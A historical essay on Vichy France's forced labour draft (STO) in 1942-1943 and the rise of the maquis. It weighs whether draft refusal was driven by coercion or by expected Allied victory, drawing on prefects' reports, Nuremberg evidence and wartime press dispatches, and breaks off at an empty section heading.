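# Forced Labour Conscription in France and the Growth of the Maquis in 1943

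## Occupied France, the German labour shortage and the two explanations

Between the autumn of 1942 and the summer of 1944, the French government at Vichy drafted some 600,000 to 650,000 people to work in Germany, replacing German workers who had gone into the army. The figure comes from Raphaël Spina's doctoral thesis, *La France et les Français devant le service du travail obligatoire (1942-1945)*, the first scholarly nationwide study of the subject. People usually call the draft the STO, after the *Service du travail obligatoire* (compulsory labour service) that Vichy created by a law of 16 February 1943, although a law of 4 September 1942 had already allowed the authorities to send workers against their will. Most of the men called up went, but some 200,000 to 250,000 evaded the draft, and a minority of these took to the woods and mountains in bands known as the maquis, a word for Mediterranean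 scrub that entered everyday French in March 1943.

The demand for labour itself may have driven the men who refused to go, because going to Germany had come to look worse than hiding. Or they may have refused because they had begun to believe that Germany would lose the war. Both pressures grew over the same months and largely from the same cause, which makes them hard to tell apart without some background.

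### France after the armistice

German armies defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940. Marshal Philippe Pétain, a revered commander of the First World War, took over the government on 16 June, and his government signed an armistice on 22 June. Germany would occupy three-fifths of the country, including, as German History in Documents and Images notes, all the major industrial areas of the north. Pétain's government settled in Vichy, in the unoccupied south, and a guarded demarcation line separated the two zones. French prefects, gendarmes and town halls kept working in both, and when the labour draft came, French officials held the registers and handed out the ration cards.

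The Nord and the Pas-de-Calais, on the Belgian border, were an exception because a German command in Brussels governed them. According to Spina's *La Résistance face au Service du Travail Obligatoire* (2019), the occupiers were rounding people up for labour there as early as 1940 and 1941, and the censors kept the news from the rest of France.

Article 20 of the armistice also kept captured French soldiers in Germany, according to the Armistice Museum's summary (2018). The French school publisher Nathan puts their number at 1.8 million. Nearly every village had somebody in a camp. Pierre Laval, who returned to head the government under Pétain in April 1942, built the first labour scheme, the Relève of June 1942, around these prisoners. Germany was to free one of them for every three skilled workers who went there.

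The unoccupied zone lasted until November 1942. American and British troops landed in French North Africa on the 8th, and on the 11th German troops crossed the demarcation line while Italian troops took over most of the country east of the Rhône. Vichy kept its ministries and police but no longer had any territory free of foreign soldiers. Parts of the south, especially the mountains, had few occupying troops.

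### Why Germany wanted French workers

Much of what historians know about the German side comes from the trial of the major war criminals at Nuremberg, where the French prosecutor Herzog presented the case on forced labour in January 1946. His evidence, in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, consists largely of minutes, letters and orders by the officials who ran the programme. Herzog chose these documents to convict, but the officials wrote them for one another at the time and were unusually frank about motives.

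Germany was short of workers because its army kept drafting them. On 29 January 1942, as losses mounted in the first winter of the war in Russia, an official in Göring's economic planning office named Mansfeld sent the occupation authorities in western Europe a directive, also reproduced by Harvard Law School Library. He wrote that army call-ups had worsened the labour shortage and that the occupied countries must supply far more workers. The authorities were to seek volunteers first and prepare to use force. Few people in France volunteered. Spina counts about 250,000 in four years, the lowest share of the population in western Europe.

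Hitler appointed Fritz Sauckel, the Nazi party chief of Thuringia, plenipotentiary general for labour on 21 March 1942, according to the Nuremberg judgment on PHDN, a French history site. Over the next two and a half years Sauckel moved more than eight million people to Germany, most of them Soviets and Poles. France ranked third in the number of workers it supplied and first in skilled workers, who were the ones Sauckel wanted. Germany had kept its own machinists and toolmakers out of the army because the arms factories could not run without them, and it needed trained replacements before it could draft them.

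On 11 January 1943, Sauckel told a meeting of labour officials in Paris that the front needed 700,000 soldiers and that the arms industry would have to give up 200,000 key workers by the end of March. He wanted 150,000 French specialists to replace most of these workers, with the other 50,000 coming from the Netherlands, Belgium and elsewhere. He also wanted 100,000 unskilled French workers, which brought the French quota to 250,000 by the middle of March. A week earlier, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had telephoned from Hitler's headquarters to pass on a decision that recruiters need no longer give Frenchmen special consideration. Sauckel's note of the call is on PHDN.

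At that time the Soviets had the German Sixth Army, about 300,000 men by the count in Macmillan's *The War in Europe, 1942–1945*, surrounded at Stalingrad. Germany's losses therefore raised the quota on France some weeks before the Sixth Army surrendered.

### A draft under French law

The French state exiled its own citizens through its own legislation, which Spina calls exceptional in occupied Europe. In Belgium and the Netherlands, German authorities imposed labour controls by ordinance. On 16 February 1943, the date of the STO law, Sauckel told a planning meeting in Berlin that his staff had won Laval over after difficult discussions and that Germany was now "legally qualified to recruit in France, with the assistance of the French Government".

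Accounts differ on how much responsibility the French government bore for the law. Herzog argued that Sauckel had imposed it on a "pseudo-government", though as Sauckel's prosecutor he could hardly have argued otherwise. Spina assigns more responsibility to Laval, who wrote to the German foreign minister, Ribbentrop, on 12 May 1942 and offered French labour before the Germans had pressed their demand. In practice, a man who refused his call-up had to break his own country's law, and French gendarmes would come looking for him.

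### The quotas and the war

Historians call each round of German quotas for France a Sauckel action, and Herzog counted four. Some of the totals are uncertain. Sauckel first requested 150,000 skilled men, but on 26 August 1942 a German official named Michel claimed that Laval had promised 350,000 workers, including 150,000 metalworkers. The figure for 1944 comes from a newspaper report of Herzog's speech, reprinted in TimeGhost's *The Nuremberg Trial*. Most of the dates for military events come from Newsday's *World War II* and the American Veterans Center's *WWII Curriculum*.

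| Date | Demand for French labour | War events |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | First Sauckel action: 150,000 skilled workers; Laval announces the Relève on 22 June | |
| 4 September 1942 | First draft law, to fill the same quota | |
| 23 October to 4 November 1942 | | British victory at El Alamein, in Egypt |
| 8 November 1942 | | Allied landings in French North Africa |
| January 1943 | Second Sauckel action: 250,000 workers by mid-March | Sixth Army surrounded at Stalingrad |
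| 2 February 1943 | Order for a census of men born from 1912 to 1920 | German surrender at Stalingrad |
| 16 February 1943 | STO law: draft of whole year groups | |
| April 1943 | Third Sauckel action: 120,000 workers for May, 100,000 for June | |
| May 1943 | | Allies take Tunis; last Axis troops in Africa surrender |
| June 1943 | Vichy withdraws exemptions for farmers and students | |
| 10 July 1943 | | Allied landings in Sicily |
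| 25 July 1943 | | Fall of Mussolini |
| August 1943 | Germany asks for 500,000 more | |
| 8 September 1943 | | Italy's armistice with the Allies becomes public |
| Mid-September 1943 | Speer and Vichy exempt workers in factories producing for Germany | |
| January 1944 | Fourth Sauckel action: one million workers | |
| 6 June 1944 | | Allied landings in Normandy |

Why people refused is better explained by the call-ups that individual men received, or had good reason to expect, than by the quotas set in Berlin. The quota of January 1944 was the largest of all, but only some tens of thousands of people left for Germany after August 1943, because so many men had protected jobs by then and so few of the rest obeyed.

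### Evading, joining, fighting

The phrase "resistance to the STO" covers several different acts, and much confusion comes from treating figures for one as evidence about another.

A draft evader (*réfractaire*) was a man who disobeyed a call-up, fled before one came, or stayed in France when his leave from Germany ran out. Of the nearly 250,000 evaders in Spina's count, three-quarters hid on farms and a tenth at home, and only 40,000 to 50,000 joined a maquis.

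Joining a maquis meant living in a camp with other men, short of food and money and usually without weapons. Most camps did no fighting for many months, and according to Spina they began to worry the Germans seriously around the autumn of 1943. The camps also took in people who had never been called up, such as Jews, foreigners, deserters from the Axis armies and members of the Resistance whom the police had identified in the towns.

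Taking up arms was a separate decision from evading the draft. Favereau-Brozen, who ran the Resistance's maquis service in the northern zone, estimated that at least a third of evaders wanted to fight. He was estimating what they wanted rather than what they did, and his job was to turn evaders into soldiers. Spina adds that the maquis recruits of spring 1944 joined more to fight in the approaching battles of the Liberation than to escape the draft. The number of armed maquisards in June 1944 is therefore weak evidence of why young men evaded the draft in March 1943.

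Some men avoided going to Germany without doing any of this. They found a protected job, talked a doctor into a certificate or joined the police. Spina coined the word *refusance* for such legal avoidance in his thesis. The count of evaders therefore understates how many people did not want to go.

### What each explanation predicts

The French had as much reason for patriotism in 1940 as in 1943, so patriotism alone does not explain why the maquis grew in 1943. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue that domestic political competition and the international context kept French nationalism from turning into wholesale resistance. Something had to change before large numbers of people would act, and there are two main explanations of what it was.

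The coercion explanation is that people resisted because a demand on them became worse than the risk of refusing it. That risk was considerable, because an order by Hitler of 8 September 1942 made food and clothing cards in the occupied west depend on a certificate of employment. A man who refused an assigned job could therefore lose his legal supply of food. If this explanation is right, refusal should jump within weeks of a call-up and decline when the call-ups stop, whatever the news from the front. It should be concentrated among those the draft reached: factory workers in the autumn of 1942, men born from 1920 to 1922 in the spring of 1943, and farmers' sons after they lost their exemption in June. It should be much less common among women and among men of fifty, except when they were protecting a son or a husband.

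The expected-victory explanation is that people resisted because they came to believe that Germany would lose. If so, refusal should rise after El Alamein, Stalingrad, Tunis and the fall of Mussolini, whether or not that month's labour quota was heavy, and it should keep rising after September 1943. It should also spread to people who were not going to be drafted. A 45-year-old gendarme who stopped looking for evaders, for example, was not avoiding the draft himself, but he may well have been thinking about who would govern France in a year's time.

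The two explanations are harder to separate by geography. If coercion drove refusal, it should have been most common where the draft fell most heavily. If news of Allied victories drove it, refusal should have been more evenly spread, because radio carried the news to the whole country. But men also needed somewhere to go, so a mountain district full of evaders fits either explanation. Spina observes that departures under the first draft law were proportional to the density of German troops, though this may reflect only men's chances of evading the draft.

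The ages of resisters are also ambiguous evidence. A quarter of French resisters in 1944 were born between 1920 and 1924, roughly the birth years subject to the STO, which is consistent with coercion, but armed groups mostly recruit young men anyway. Both explanations must also account for widespread obedience. According to *Working in the Enemy's Country* (Spina, 2017), Vichy's compulsion met 92 per cent of German labour requirements before the summer of 1943, a period that includes both Stalingrad and the largest call-ups of the war.

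### One cause behind both

The main difficulty in separating the two explanations is that German defeats both persuaded people in France that Germany might lose and increased Germany's demand for French workers. The German army replaced its dead and captured soldiers with men from the factories, which sent Sauckel back to Paris for more labour. Refusal would therefore rise along with both the quotas and the Allied victories, whether people cared only about who was winning or only about staying out of Germany. The problem is worst for February 1943, because the order for a census of men born from 1912 to 1920 bears the same date as the surrender at Stalingrad, and the STO law followed two weeks later.

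The two causes also affected each other. Belief in an early Allied victory made hiding easier to face, because a man might endure six months in a barn but not five years. The draft could in turn strengthen that belief. The BBC told its French listeners that workers who went to Germany released Germans for the army, and a listener could easily conclude that Germany was running out of men.

Some comparisons still help to separate the two explanations. Between June and October 1942, German demand for labour rose while German armies were advancing towards the Volga and the Caucasus, so Allied victories explain little of the refusal in those months. After September 1943, the call-ups fell away while the Allies kept winning. Neither period fully isolates one cause, because in 1942 nobody had yet organised hiding places, and by the winter of 1943 thousands of men were already outlaws and could not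 simply go home when the quotas eased. Historians can also compare people at a single date, when all of them had heard the same news but only some had received a call-up.

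## The exchange for prisoners and the draft law of September 1942

Sauckel made his first demand on 15 May 1942, asking Laval's government for 150,000 skilled workers and 100,000 labourers by the end of July, a deadline that later slipped to the end of August. These figures come from de Taillac's history of the French labour inspectorate, *L'inspection du travail et la main-d'œuvre sous l'Occupation* (2020). Accounts that put the first quota at 150,000 count only the skilled workers.

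### Three workers for one prisoner

Laval and Sauckel settled the terms of the Relève in mid-June. Germany would release 50,000 prisoners of war in return for the 150,000 skilled workers. Labourers did not count towards the exchange, and volunteers could not choose which prisoners came home.

Laval presented the exchange as a debt of honour in a radio speech on the evening of 22 June. He told listeners that soldiers had risked their lives to protect the workers during the war, and that the workers could now repay them. The speech became famous for another sentence: "I wish for Germany's victory, because without it Bolshevism would tomorrow take hold everywhere." The resistance movement Libération was still quoting it against him in a leaflet at the end of the year (Archives départementales du Var, *Tract de la Résistance rédigé par le mouvement "Libération"*).

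The prefects' monthly reports to Vichy are the best evidence of how workers responded to the offer. *Extrait des synthèses mensuelles des rapports des préfets de Vichy* (2003), published by the labour ministry's history committee, contains summaries of them. The prefects had orders to promote the Relève, so their admissions of failure deserve more trust than their claims of success. In July they wrote that workers disliked leaving France, feared the bombing of German cities and doubted that prisoners would return. The prefect of Seine-et-Oise, outside Paris, added that his workers blamed the occupiers for their misery and did not want to make equipment for troops fighting Russia. Workers in the south already feared that the government would close factories and force people to go.

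By August the number of prisoners returned had disappointed even supporters of the exchange. The first train, with 1,000 freed prisoners, reached Compiègne on 11 August. In the department of Loire-Inférieure, around Nantes, 821 workers left in July and August, 422 of them skilled, and 27 prisoners came back, compared with about 140 expected at the official rate. The prefect of the Drôme, in the south-east, also saw a difficulty in recruiting, because the first volunteers had been unemployed, whereas the men recruiters now approached had steady jobs.

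About 50,000 people left over the summer, by Spina's count, but most lacked the skills Sauckel wanted. De Taillac puts the number of skilled recruits between 1 June and 1 September at 17,000, about a ninth of the quota.

### The text of the law

According to Spina, Laval had known that volunteers would never suffice and had agreed with Sauckel to try the voluntary exchange before turning to force. On 22 August Sauckel issued a directive for compulsory recruitment throughout the occupied countries. Laval preferred a French law, which would keep up the appearance of a sovereign government. French and German officials drafted it together on 2 September at the Hôtel Majestic, the headquarters of the German military command in Paris. Four ministers at first refused to sign. One of them, the agriculture minister Jacques Le Roy Ladurie, resigned on 11 September and later joined the Resistance. The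 law is dated 4 September, but Vichy did not publish it until the 13th.

Article 2 of the September 1942 law applied to men over 18 and under 50 and to unmarried women over 21 and under 35, provided that a doctor found them fit. The Comité d'histoire and the Var archives both quote the article. De Taillac's account gives the women's ages but leaves out the word "unmarried", which makes the law look much broader than it was.

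The article allowed the government to assign these people to any work it judged useful "in the higher interest of the nation". It did not mention Germany, but Laval's ministers decided that this included work in German factories. Other provisions made assignment harder to avoid. Men in the same age range had to show that they held a job useful to the country, and employers needed the labour inspectorate's permission to hire or dismiss. Some workers had already begun to change jobs to avoid the Relève.

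The law covered most adult men, but officials used it mainly on factory workers. In September the southern prefects reported that workers felt they alone were making sacrifices for the Relève and resented the farmers, who ate well and were getting prisoners back.

### How officials chose the workers

On 23 September the labour inspectorate began a census of factories, using lists of names that employers had to supply. French officials and German representatives then told each firm how many workers to surrender. From 15 October they added 25 per cent to these numbers to allow for people who would fail the medical examination or disappear.

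A labour inspector next visited the factory, often with a German delegate. He praised the Relève as an act of solidarity with the prisoners and explained the pay and conditions in Germany. Officials picked men by skill, age and family responsibilities, using criteria the employer helped to set, and sent them to a doctor. At first they posted the names in the workshops, but this caused such anger in several plants that they switched to letters. Each man then had to sign a contract, because Vichy still called the scheme voluntary. If he refused, an instruction of 3 October allowed the inspector to sign for him.

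De Taillac describes how this worked at a Paris factory of Gnome et Rhône, an aircraft-engine maker. In early October the management posted about fifty notices naming 445 skilled men, all single or married without children. Twelve left on Sunday 4 October and 102 on the following Tuesday. Of 410 men due to go over the next few days, doctors had found 111 unfit, 204 had signed and 95 were still refusing. About 40 of the 95 had stopped coming to work. Nearly a third of the fit men in this group were therefore refusing to go, some three weeks before the British attacked at El Alamein.

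The company sent the refusers telegrams, and German police came to check who was at work. A further notice warned that the Germans might replace the refusers with workmates whom doctors had initially declared unfit. At the firm's Gennevilliers plant in December, all 51 men on the list left the premises. German police and soldiers took 46 others instead, regardless of age or family, and held 17 more as hostages until every drafted man reported for departure.

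If a man fled, an older colleague with children could therefore be sent to Germany in his place. Spina names this as one of the main reasons men obeyed in the autumn of 1942, along with fear of leaving their families without income and of living without identity papers or ration tickets. Serge Ravanel, a leader of Libération in the south, recalled that families often threw out the movement's messengers. They dreaded losing a son to Germany, but also the dishonour if he ignored an official summons.

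The French government was slow to punish refusal itself. Laval would not penalise defaulters except for sabotage, and he objected when the Germans proposed to punish them for breaking French law. Local practice was harsher. The German command at Orléans threatened refusers with a forced-labour camp. In Lyon one worker spent 57 days in prison, where a labour inspector urged him every day to sign. The head of the inspectorate in Montpellier, where the scheme was failing, wrote that only fear of the gendarmes could make it succeed.

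### Nantes, Oullins and Montluçon

Strikes broke out within weeks of the census. At Nantes, in the occupied zone, they lasted from 10 to 20 October 1942, and the town council resigned in sympathy. The Germans did not give way. In a report of 4 November, the prefect wrote that they had imposed a special procedure on his department, with a levy of one man for every 300 inhabitants. The German command in Nantes announced that it would treat anyone who refused a contract as a saboteur.

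The larger strike movement began on 15 October in the railway depots at Oullins, just outside Lyon, and spread through the region until the 21st. About 12,000 people took part. The day before it started, the head of the Lyon labour inspectorate had threatened a hostile meeting of workers with deportation to East Prussia. The Germans had not yet occupied the region, so the strikers were dealing with French authorities, and Vichy backed down and released those it had arrested. But departures from Lyon continued. In December the same official made his staff work on Christmas morning to fill a train.

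The Resistance had not called the October strikes, which according to Spina broke out spontaneously, and its leaders disagreed about how to respond. Some hoped for a general uprising. Jean Moulin, de Gaulle's representative in France, blocked any call to widen the movement and proposed workers' offices that would give temporary help to men who refused to leave. The plan failed because the trade unionists he expected to run the offices had no organisation behind them. In its leaflet, Libération promised workers that railwaymen would not drive the trains, that the police would not hand anyone over and that no punishment was possible if everybody refused, but it had no means of keeping these promises. It was well informed about German needs, since its figure of 133,000 skilled workers still to go is exactly the quota less the 17,000 recruited by September.

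Two protests in January 1943 achieved less than the one at Lyon. The prefect of the Loire broke a poorly coordinated strike at Firminy in the first days of the month. On 6 January the Gaullist and communist Resistance together brought a crowd to the station at Montluçon, in central France, to delay a train of drafted workers. Many of the men at first refused to get off. That night the police recaptured most of those who had escaped, and the authorities put them on a train the next day.

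More than 250,000 workers went to Germany under the law between October 1942 and February 1943. The whole Lyon movement involved less than a twentieth of that number, and most of its members were probably not on any list. Most stoppages elsewhere were short and symbolic. Workers booed the recruiters, refused to sign and sang as the trains pulled out. Spina argues that they did so largely to show that they were being forced to leave.

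### Before and after El Alamein

The Lyon strike ended two days before the battle of El Alamein began and more than two weeks before the landings in North Africa, so neither event can have caused it. The draft had just reached the factories in the middle of October, whereas the railwaymen at Oullins had no new reason to believe that Germany would lose. They may well have believed it already, since the United States had been in the war for ten months and the German army had failed to take Moscow. Coercion also better explains who protested, since farmers and factory workers heard the same war news, yet it was the workers who struck. This comparison is imperfect, because farming families had something to gain from the Relève as well as less to fear from the draft.

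Departures in November and December fit poorly with the expected-victory explanation. De Taillac counts 51,000 in October and nearly 200,000 from late September to the end of December, which leaves close to 150,000 for the last two months. The monthly rate rose by nearly half after the best Allied news of the war so far. By the end of the year 239,750 workers had gone, about 95 per cent of the quota, but the Germans had received more labourers and fewer skilled workers than they had asked for.

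The number of departures is only a rough measure of obedience, because officials were also calling up more people and there is no reliable figure for the share who refused each month. In the south, the Allied landings in North Africa also increased the pressure to obey, because German troops moved in a few days later. This is less of a problem for the Paris region, which the Germans had occupied since 1940 and which supplied half of the contracts. Trains there still filled despite hopes of an Allied victory.

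The fear of bombing that the prefects reported is harder to assign to either explanation. A man who stayed away from the Ruhr because British aircraft were attacking it was reacting to Allied strength, but he was thinking about his own safety rather than who would win. Bombing could make work in Germany more frightening without persuading anyone that the war was nearly over.

The strikes may also be poor evidence about the maquis. A striker kept his home, his ration tickets and the company of thousands of others, and could go back to work after a week, whereas a man in hiding gave all of this up for as long as the war lasted. The October strikes may therefore show only that the demand made people angry enough for a protest that required little sacrifice, while the decision to hide still depended on believing that liberation was near.

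The objection is largely right about the strikes, although the threat of arrest or of being sent to East Prussia made them riskier than they look. It applies less well to the men at Gnome et Rhône who stopped coming to work in early October. Other workers did the same. On 16 October the head of the Paris labour inspectorate wrote that many drafted workers were failing to appear for departure, and that some had left their factories as soon as the names came out. These men were risking their jobs and their legal food supply before the Allied victories of November. We don't know how many were still in hiding a month later, and a few days' absence would not have required much faith in an Allied victory.

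### The first refuges

Lasting refuges for such men appeared only at the end of 1942. Spina describes the first small maquis as fragile and short-lived. The few that survived included Robert Leblanc's in Normandy and Henri Romans-Petit's in the Ain. The Ambel farm in the Vercors began to shelter drafted workers in December. Most local people did not know these groups existed.

Their timing fits either explanation, since they came a few weeks after the landings but also after two months of call-ups, and finding a remote farm and someone willing to feed the men took time. Few people had yet thought of keeping men in the woods, least of all in winter. The countryside also had a reputation, which Spina considers exaggerated, for loyalty to Pétain and for wanting the prisoners home whatever sacrifice that required.

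Most of the drafted workers were far from the mountains. The northern zone supplied most of the departures, but its resistance movements were less well coordinated than those in the south and received less money from London. In May 1943 Moulin was still giving the southern movements four times as much. Even a Paris metalworker who believed the broadcast about the North African landings in November 1942 could have had nowhere to hide.

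## Haute-Savoie in March 1943

The law of 16 February 1943 selected men by age rather than by trade, and applied to those born between the last quarter of 1919 and the end of 1922. Vichy at first exempted farmers and students, but factory workers were no longer alone in fearing a summons. Spina counts 165,000 departures in six weeks and calls this an exodus without precedent in French history. During those weeks, some of the men due to leave went up into the mountains of Haute-Savoie, an Alpine department between Lake Geneva and Mont Blanc, on the Swiss and Italian borders.

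### Who went, and where

Dereymez (2007), in *Les Alpes du Nord en 1940-1944*, dates the first camps of draft evaders in Haute-Savoie to 23 February, a week after the law, and lists others in neighbouring Savoie the same month. These men moved early, while officials were still summoning people to medical boards. One summons, from Saint-Jean-de-Maurienne in Savoie, is dated 27 February. Most young men attended, because a doctor might exempt them. According to Spina, those who decided afterwards to disappear had only two or three days to find a way. The first STO train from Grenoble, to the south, did not leave until 16 March.

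Foreign newspapers relied on Swiss reports and on correspondents at the frontier, who mixed fact with rumour. Papers Past's *French Guerrillas*, a set of dispatches of 15 and 16 March from New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, places the centre of the movement around Thonon, a town of 8,000 people on the southern shore of Lake Geneva. It reports that many men had travelled there from distant parts of France hoping to enter Switzerland, and joined the men in the hills when they could not. This detail, which suggests that the mountains were a second choice for many of them, is easier to believe than most of the dispatch, which also claims that the guerrillas shot down three German bombers.

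Some fugitives did get across the border. *The Mountains as a Place of Resistance* (Gastaut, 2024) describes how Father Payot, the priest of Vallorcine, hid people in his church tower and organised their passage with the help of mountain guides. At nearby Chamonix, draft evaders working on the Aiguille du Midi cable car hid in the mountains.

The first camps in the region lay between 800 and 1,500 metres, above the villages and below the summer pastures, where farmers already had buildings. Few men went near the high peaks. A hut could shelter a handful of men, but Gastaut thinks living with local people was the best arrangement. Food was the main difficulty, because the mountains produced less than the plains and the men depended on what farmers would give them.

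Claude Barbier's work on the Haute-Savoie maquis supports this unheroic picture. He defended his thesis on the subject at the Sorbonne in 2011, after research in French, German, British, American and Swiss archives, according to La Salévienne (2011), a local history society of which he was vice-president. An article on his later book, reproduced by La Salévienne, reports his finding that the maquis on the Glières plateau in 1944, where three-quarters of the men were of draft age, grew out of evaders who had been hiding from Vichy's police in alpine farms. He rejects the older story that young men eager to fight gathered there spontaneously.

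### Vichy's police and the Italian army

Vichy responded by trying to starve the men out. The Daily Telegraph's correspondent in Zurich reported that 1,000 guards had arrived in Thonon. Another force set up its headquarters at Evian, along the lake, and patrolled the area to cut off food supplies. The authorities reportedly demanded surrender by the evening of 15 March. According to most reports, the guards sympathised with the men they were looking for. This may be true, but it was also what Allied readers wanted to hear.

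By 17 March correspondents were describing a much larger operation. *French Defiance*, on Papers Past, reports that SS troopers led motorised police along the mountain roads day and night without meeting any guerrillas. Algiers radio and a spokesman for de Gaulle's movement in London both announced martial law in Haute-Savoie. Dereymez's chronology lists no such measure for March 1943 and dates the decree imposing a state of siege to 31 January 1944, so the announcement was probably wrong.

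Haute-Savoie was in the Italian zone of occupation, and the Italians had less reason than Vichy to hunt for men whom Germany wanted. Emprin (2009), in *Die Folgen des Waffenstillstands vom 8. September 1943*, writes that they mainly wanted to watch the French prefecture, the central post office and what remained of Vichy's army. Resistance attacks on Vichy did not trouble them and sometimes suited them. They worried more about young men joining the maquis, but they were slow to act. According to a dispatch of 16 March, regular Italian units were attacking the guerrillas, but according to another a day later, they were guarding the frontier and taking no part in the search. The second account is more likely, since the first Italian attacks on camps that Dereymez records took place between 10 and 18 May. More followed from 13 to 17 June, and on 30 July evaders and resisters captured in Haute-Savoie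 received prison sentences of two to ten years.

The first camps therefore had over two months before an army moved against them. Men in the German-occupied north had no such interval.

### How many there were

In March the BBC made the "5,000" draft evaders of Haute-Savoie famous, but neither that figure nor the higher ones in newspapers came from a count. A correspondent of The Times put the guerrillas at between 15,000 and 17,000, and the Wanganui Chronicle's *French Guerrillas* (1943) repeated a claim, attributed to Swiss reports, that France had 100,000 active partisans.

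The BBC's figure of 5,000 is hard to believe if it refers only to men living in camps by the middle of March. That would be at least a tenth of all the evaders who joined a maquis in France during the war. According to Gastaut, 300 to 400 resisters from the Isère, the department around Grenoble, joined mountain camps in 1943, and 467 resisters went up to Glières early in 1944, when the Resistance was far better organised. The BBC's figure is more plausible if it covers every man in Haute-Savoie who had failed to report, including those hiding with relatives. Spina calls the story of the 5,000 a myth that the BBC forged, and he seems to object as much to the glorification of the men as to the number.

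The evidence on surrenders is also thin. The Wanganui Chronicle's *French Waiting* (1943), a London dispatch of 18 March, cited a Tribune de Genève report that 100 men had surrendered after police arrested local people who had been feeding them. Algiers radio admitted that the rest had almost no food or ammunition. Six days later, according to Papers Past's *Refusal of French*, only a small minority had surrendered and most were still holding out. A hundred men would be 2 per cent of the BBC's figure of 5,000 but 20 per cent of a group of 500.

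Many men probably slipped home or moved to another farm, but neither report gives a number. The Italians attacked camps in May and June, so some men certainly stayed.

### Money, arms and an order to revolt

The Resistance had not planned any of this. Its military branch, the Armée secrète (Secret Army), had set up a staff in Haute-Savoie on 1 January 1943, but it had no stock of food, clothing or weapons for hundreds of new arrivals. Many Resistance activists across France were of draft age and had to hide too, and some lost touch with their movement. Resistance leaders warned London that the draft might empty their ranks because it took the young men and workers they recruited from.

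Claude Bourdet, a leader of the resistance movement Combat, recalled that people outside the Resistance imagined it as a powerful organisation. Young men reached the forests assuming that someone would take charge of them, and soon they would be asking for guns. Bourdet's regional heads sent increasingly anxious appeals for help.

The money for such help came from London through Jean Moulin, who was in London from 15 February to 19 March and did not at first understand what was happening. His young secretary, Daniel Cordier, was alone in Lyon with the funds. Henri Frenay and Emmanuel d'Astier, leaders of the MUR, the merged resistance movements of the southern zone, demanded more for the camps and were furious to learn that the March payments would not rise, for technical reasons. In desperation, they tried to force London to act by issuing a joint circular ordering a general insurrection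 against the departures. Georges Bidault and Jacques Baumel, the secretary-general of the MUR, made sure that nobody carried it out. They were surely right, since unarmed crowds would have faced the German army more than a year before the Allies landed in Normandy.

The quarrel peaked on 12 March, when the movements' leaders turned on Cordier at a meeting in the rue de l'Hôtel-de-Ville in Lyon. Even his friend Yves Farge, a journalist, threatened to disown him. Cordier was about to release 800,000 francs for the evaders on his own authority when a message from Moulin at last allowed him to increase the payments. Moulin still did not see that the draft required spending on a different scale.

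Moulin also asked the Royal Air Force to drop weapons in Haute-Savoie on the night of 14 to 15 March. Spina writes only that the operation could not take place in good conditions, because of the difficulty of flying over the Alps and the lack of means on the ground to receive the arms. Dereymez dates the first drop of arms, ammunition and food on the Glières plateau to 21 March. The dispatches reporting that Allied aircraft were supplying the guerrillas every night from 8 March were therefore almost certainly false.

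The British did not yet want to arm the camps, so better weather would not have solved the problem. *The maquis*, on the French state's remembrance site Chemins de mémoire, notes that immediate action in France was not a British priority and that arms drops remained inadequate until spring 1944. Early guerrilla fighting might have led Germany to send more troops to France, where the Allies intended to land. De Gaulle's staff also preferred small teams of saboteurs to large groups of untrained young men, and even the Communist Party would rather have fought in the towns.

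Moulin was also cautious because he had worked hard to keep the Resistance's political and military sides apart, and he feared that Frenay would use the maquis to build a second secret army under his own control. In April and May the two men fell out because Frenay wanted to give the Americans intelligence in exchange for money for the camps.

### From a local flight to a national example

The BBC's French team gave more effort to the labour draft than to any other subject. Jean Oberlé, one of its broadcasters, devised the slogan "Ne va pas en Allemagne" ("Don't go to Germany") in 1942, and the team broadcast it in a whisper nearly 1,500 times in 1943. Using documents from resisters inside the French administration, the team exposed living conditions in Germany and Laval's talks with the Germans. A former agriculture minister addressed farmers, a senior civil servant addressed officials,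 and announcers warned overzealous policemen by name.

These broadcasts also told people about refusals elsewhere in France, which the censored press would not report. A man in Lille could learn from London that workers in Lyon had gone on strike. The story of Haute-Savoie was more useful to him than news of a strike, because it described men who had escaped the draft. By contrast, the crowds who blocked the railway at Romans-sur-Isère on 9 and 10 March delayed a train of drafted workers by a few hours at most.

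The expression *prendre le maquis* ("to take to the maquis") was already current in late 1942, according to Chemins de mémoire, and in the first half of March 1943 "maquis" passed into everyday speech. Men called up for forced labour, even those who had never seen a mountain, now had a name for what they might do instead.

The broadcasts cannot have caused the first flight, since the camps of 23 February came before them. Nor did they stop people from leaving for Germany that month. Spina nevertheless argues that the BBC, by glorifying the men of Haute-Savoie, encouraged others across the country to break the law. The dispatches of 17 March mention recruits arriving from other regions, but rumour, family contacts or the Swiss border could also have drawn them.

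The broadcasts, if they had any effect, may have worked by raising hopes of an early landing. Algiers radio openly encouraged such hopes, telling the guerrillas, "It will not be long now." These hopes probably mattered most to men already in the mountains, who had to decide each day whether to stay. The Allies did not land in France for another fifteen months. The one group known to have surrendered in March reportedly did so after losing its food suppliers, which is weak evidence that supplies mattered more than hopes at that point.

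News of other men's refusal could influence a man who expected a long war by showing him that escape was possible and that the police had not caught everybody. It also made refusal less shameful, which mattered in families that had thought of a summons as a duty. Spina adds that evaders heard on the radio, or from villagers who had listened to it, that the outside world knew of and admired them, which helped them hold out.

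Sociologists describe this kind of influence with threshold models. Suppose ten men have received the same call-up and hold the same opinion of the war. One will hide whatever the others do, the second will hide if he knows of one man who has, the third if he knows of two, and so on. As news of each escape spreads, all ten eventually hide. If the second man needs two examples instead of one, the first man hides alone. Small differences in courage or information can greatly change how many men refuse, even under the same quota and with the same war news. An exaggerated figure on the radio can start the process just as a true one can, if people believe it.

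The coercion explanation can account for part of this, because refusing is less risky when others also refuse. But under that explanation refusals should follow the call-ups, whereas an example can keep spreading after the demand that prompted it has eased. The expected-victory explanation can account for another part, if listeners took the defiance of 5,000 men as a sign that Germany was weakening. A rise in refusals in April or May 1943 could therefore be a delayed effect of the example set in March, even without a new quota or Allied victory.

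Obedience also spreads by example, and in March 1943 most people saw full trains leaving for Germany. A young man in a northern industrial town might hear about Haute-Savoie and then see half his workshop leave the next morning.

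## Why departures collapsed in the summer of 1943

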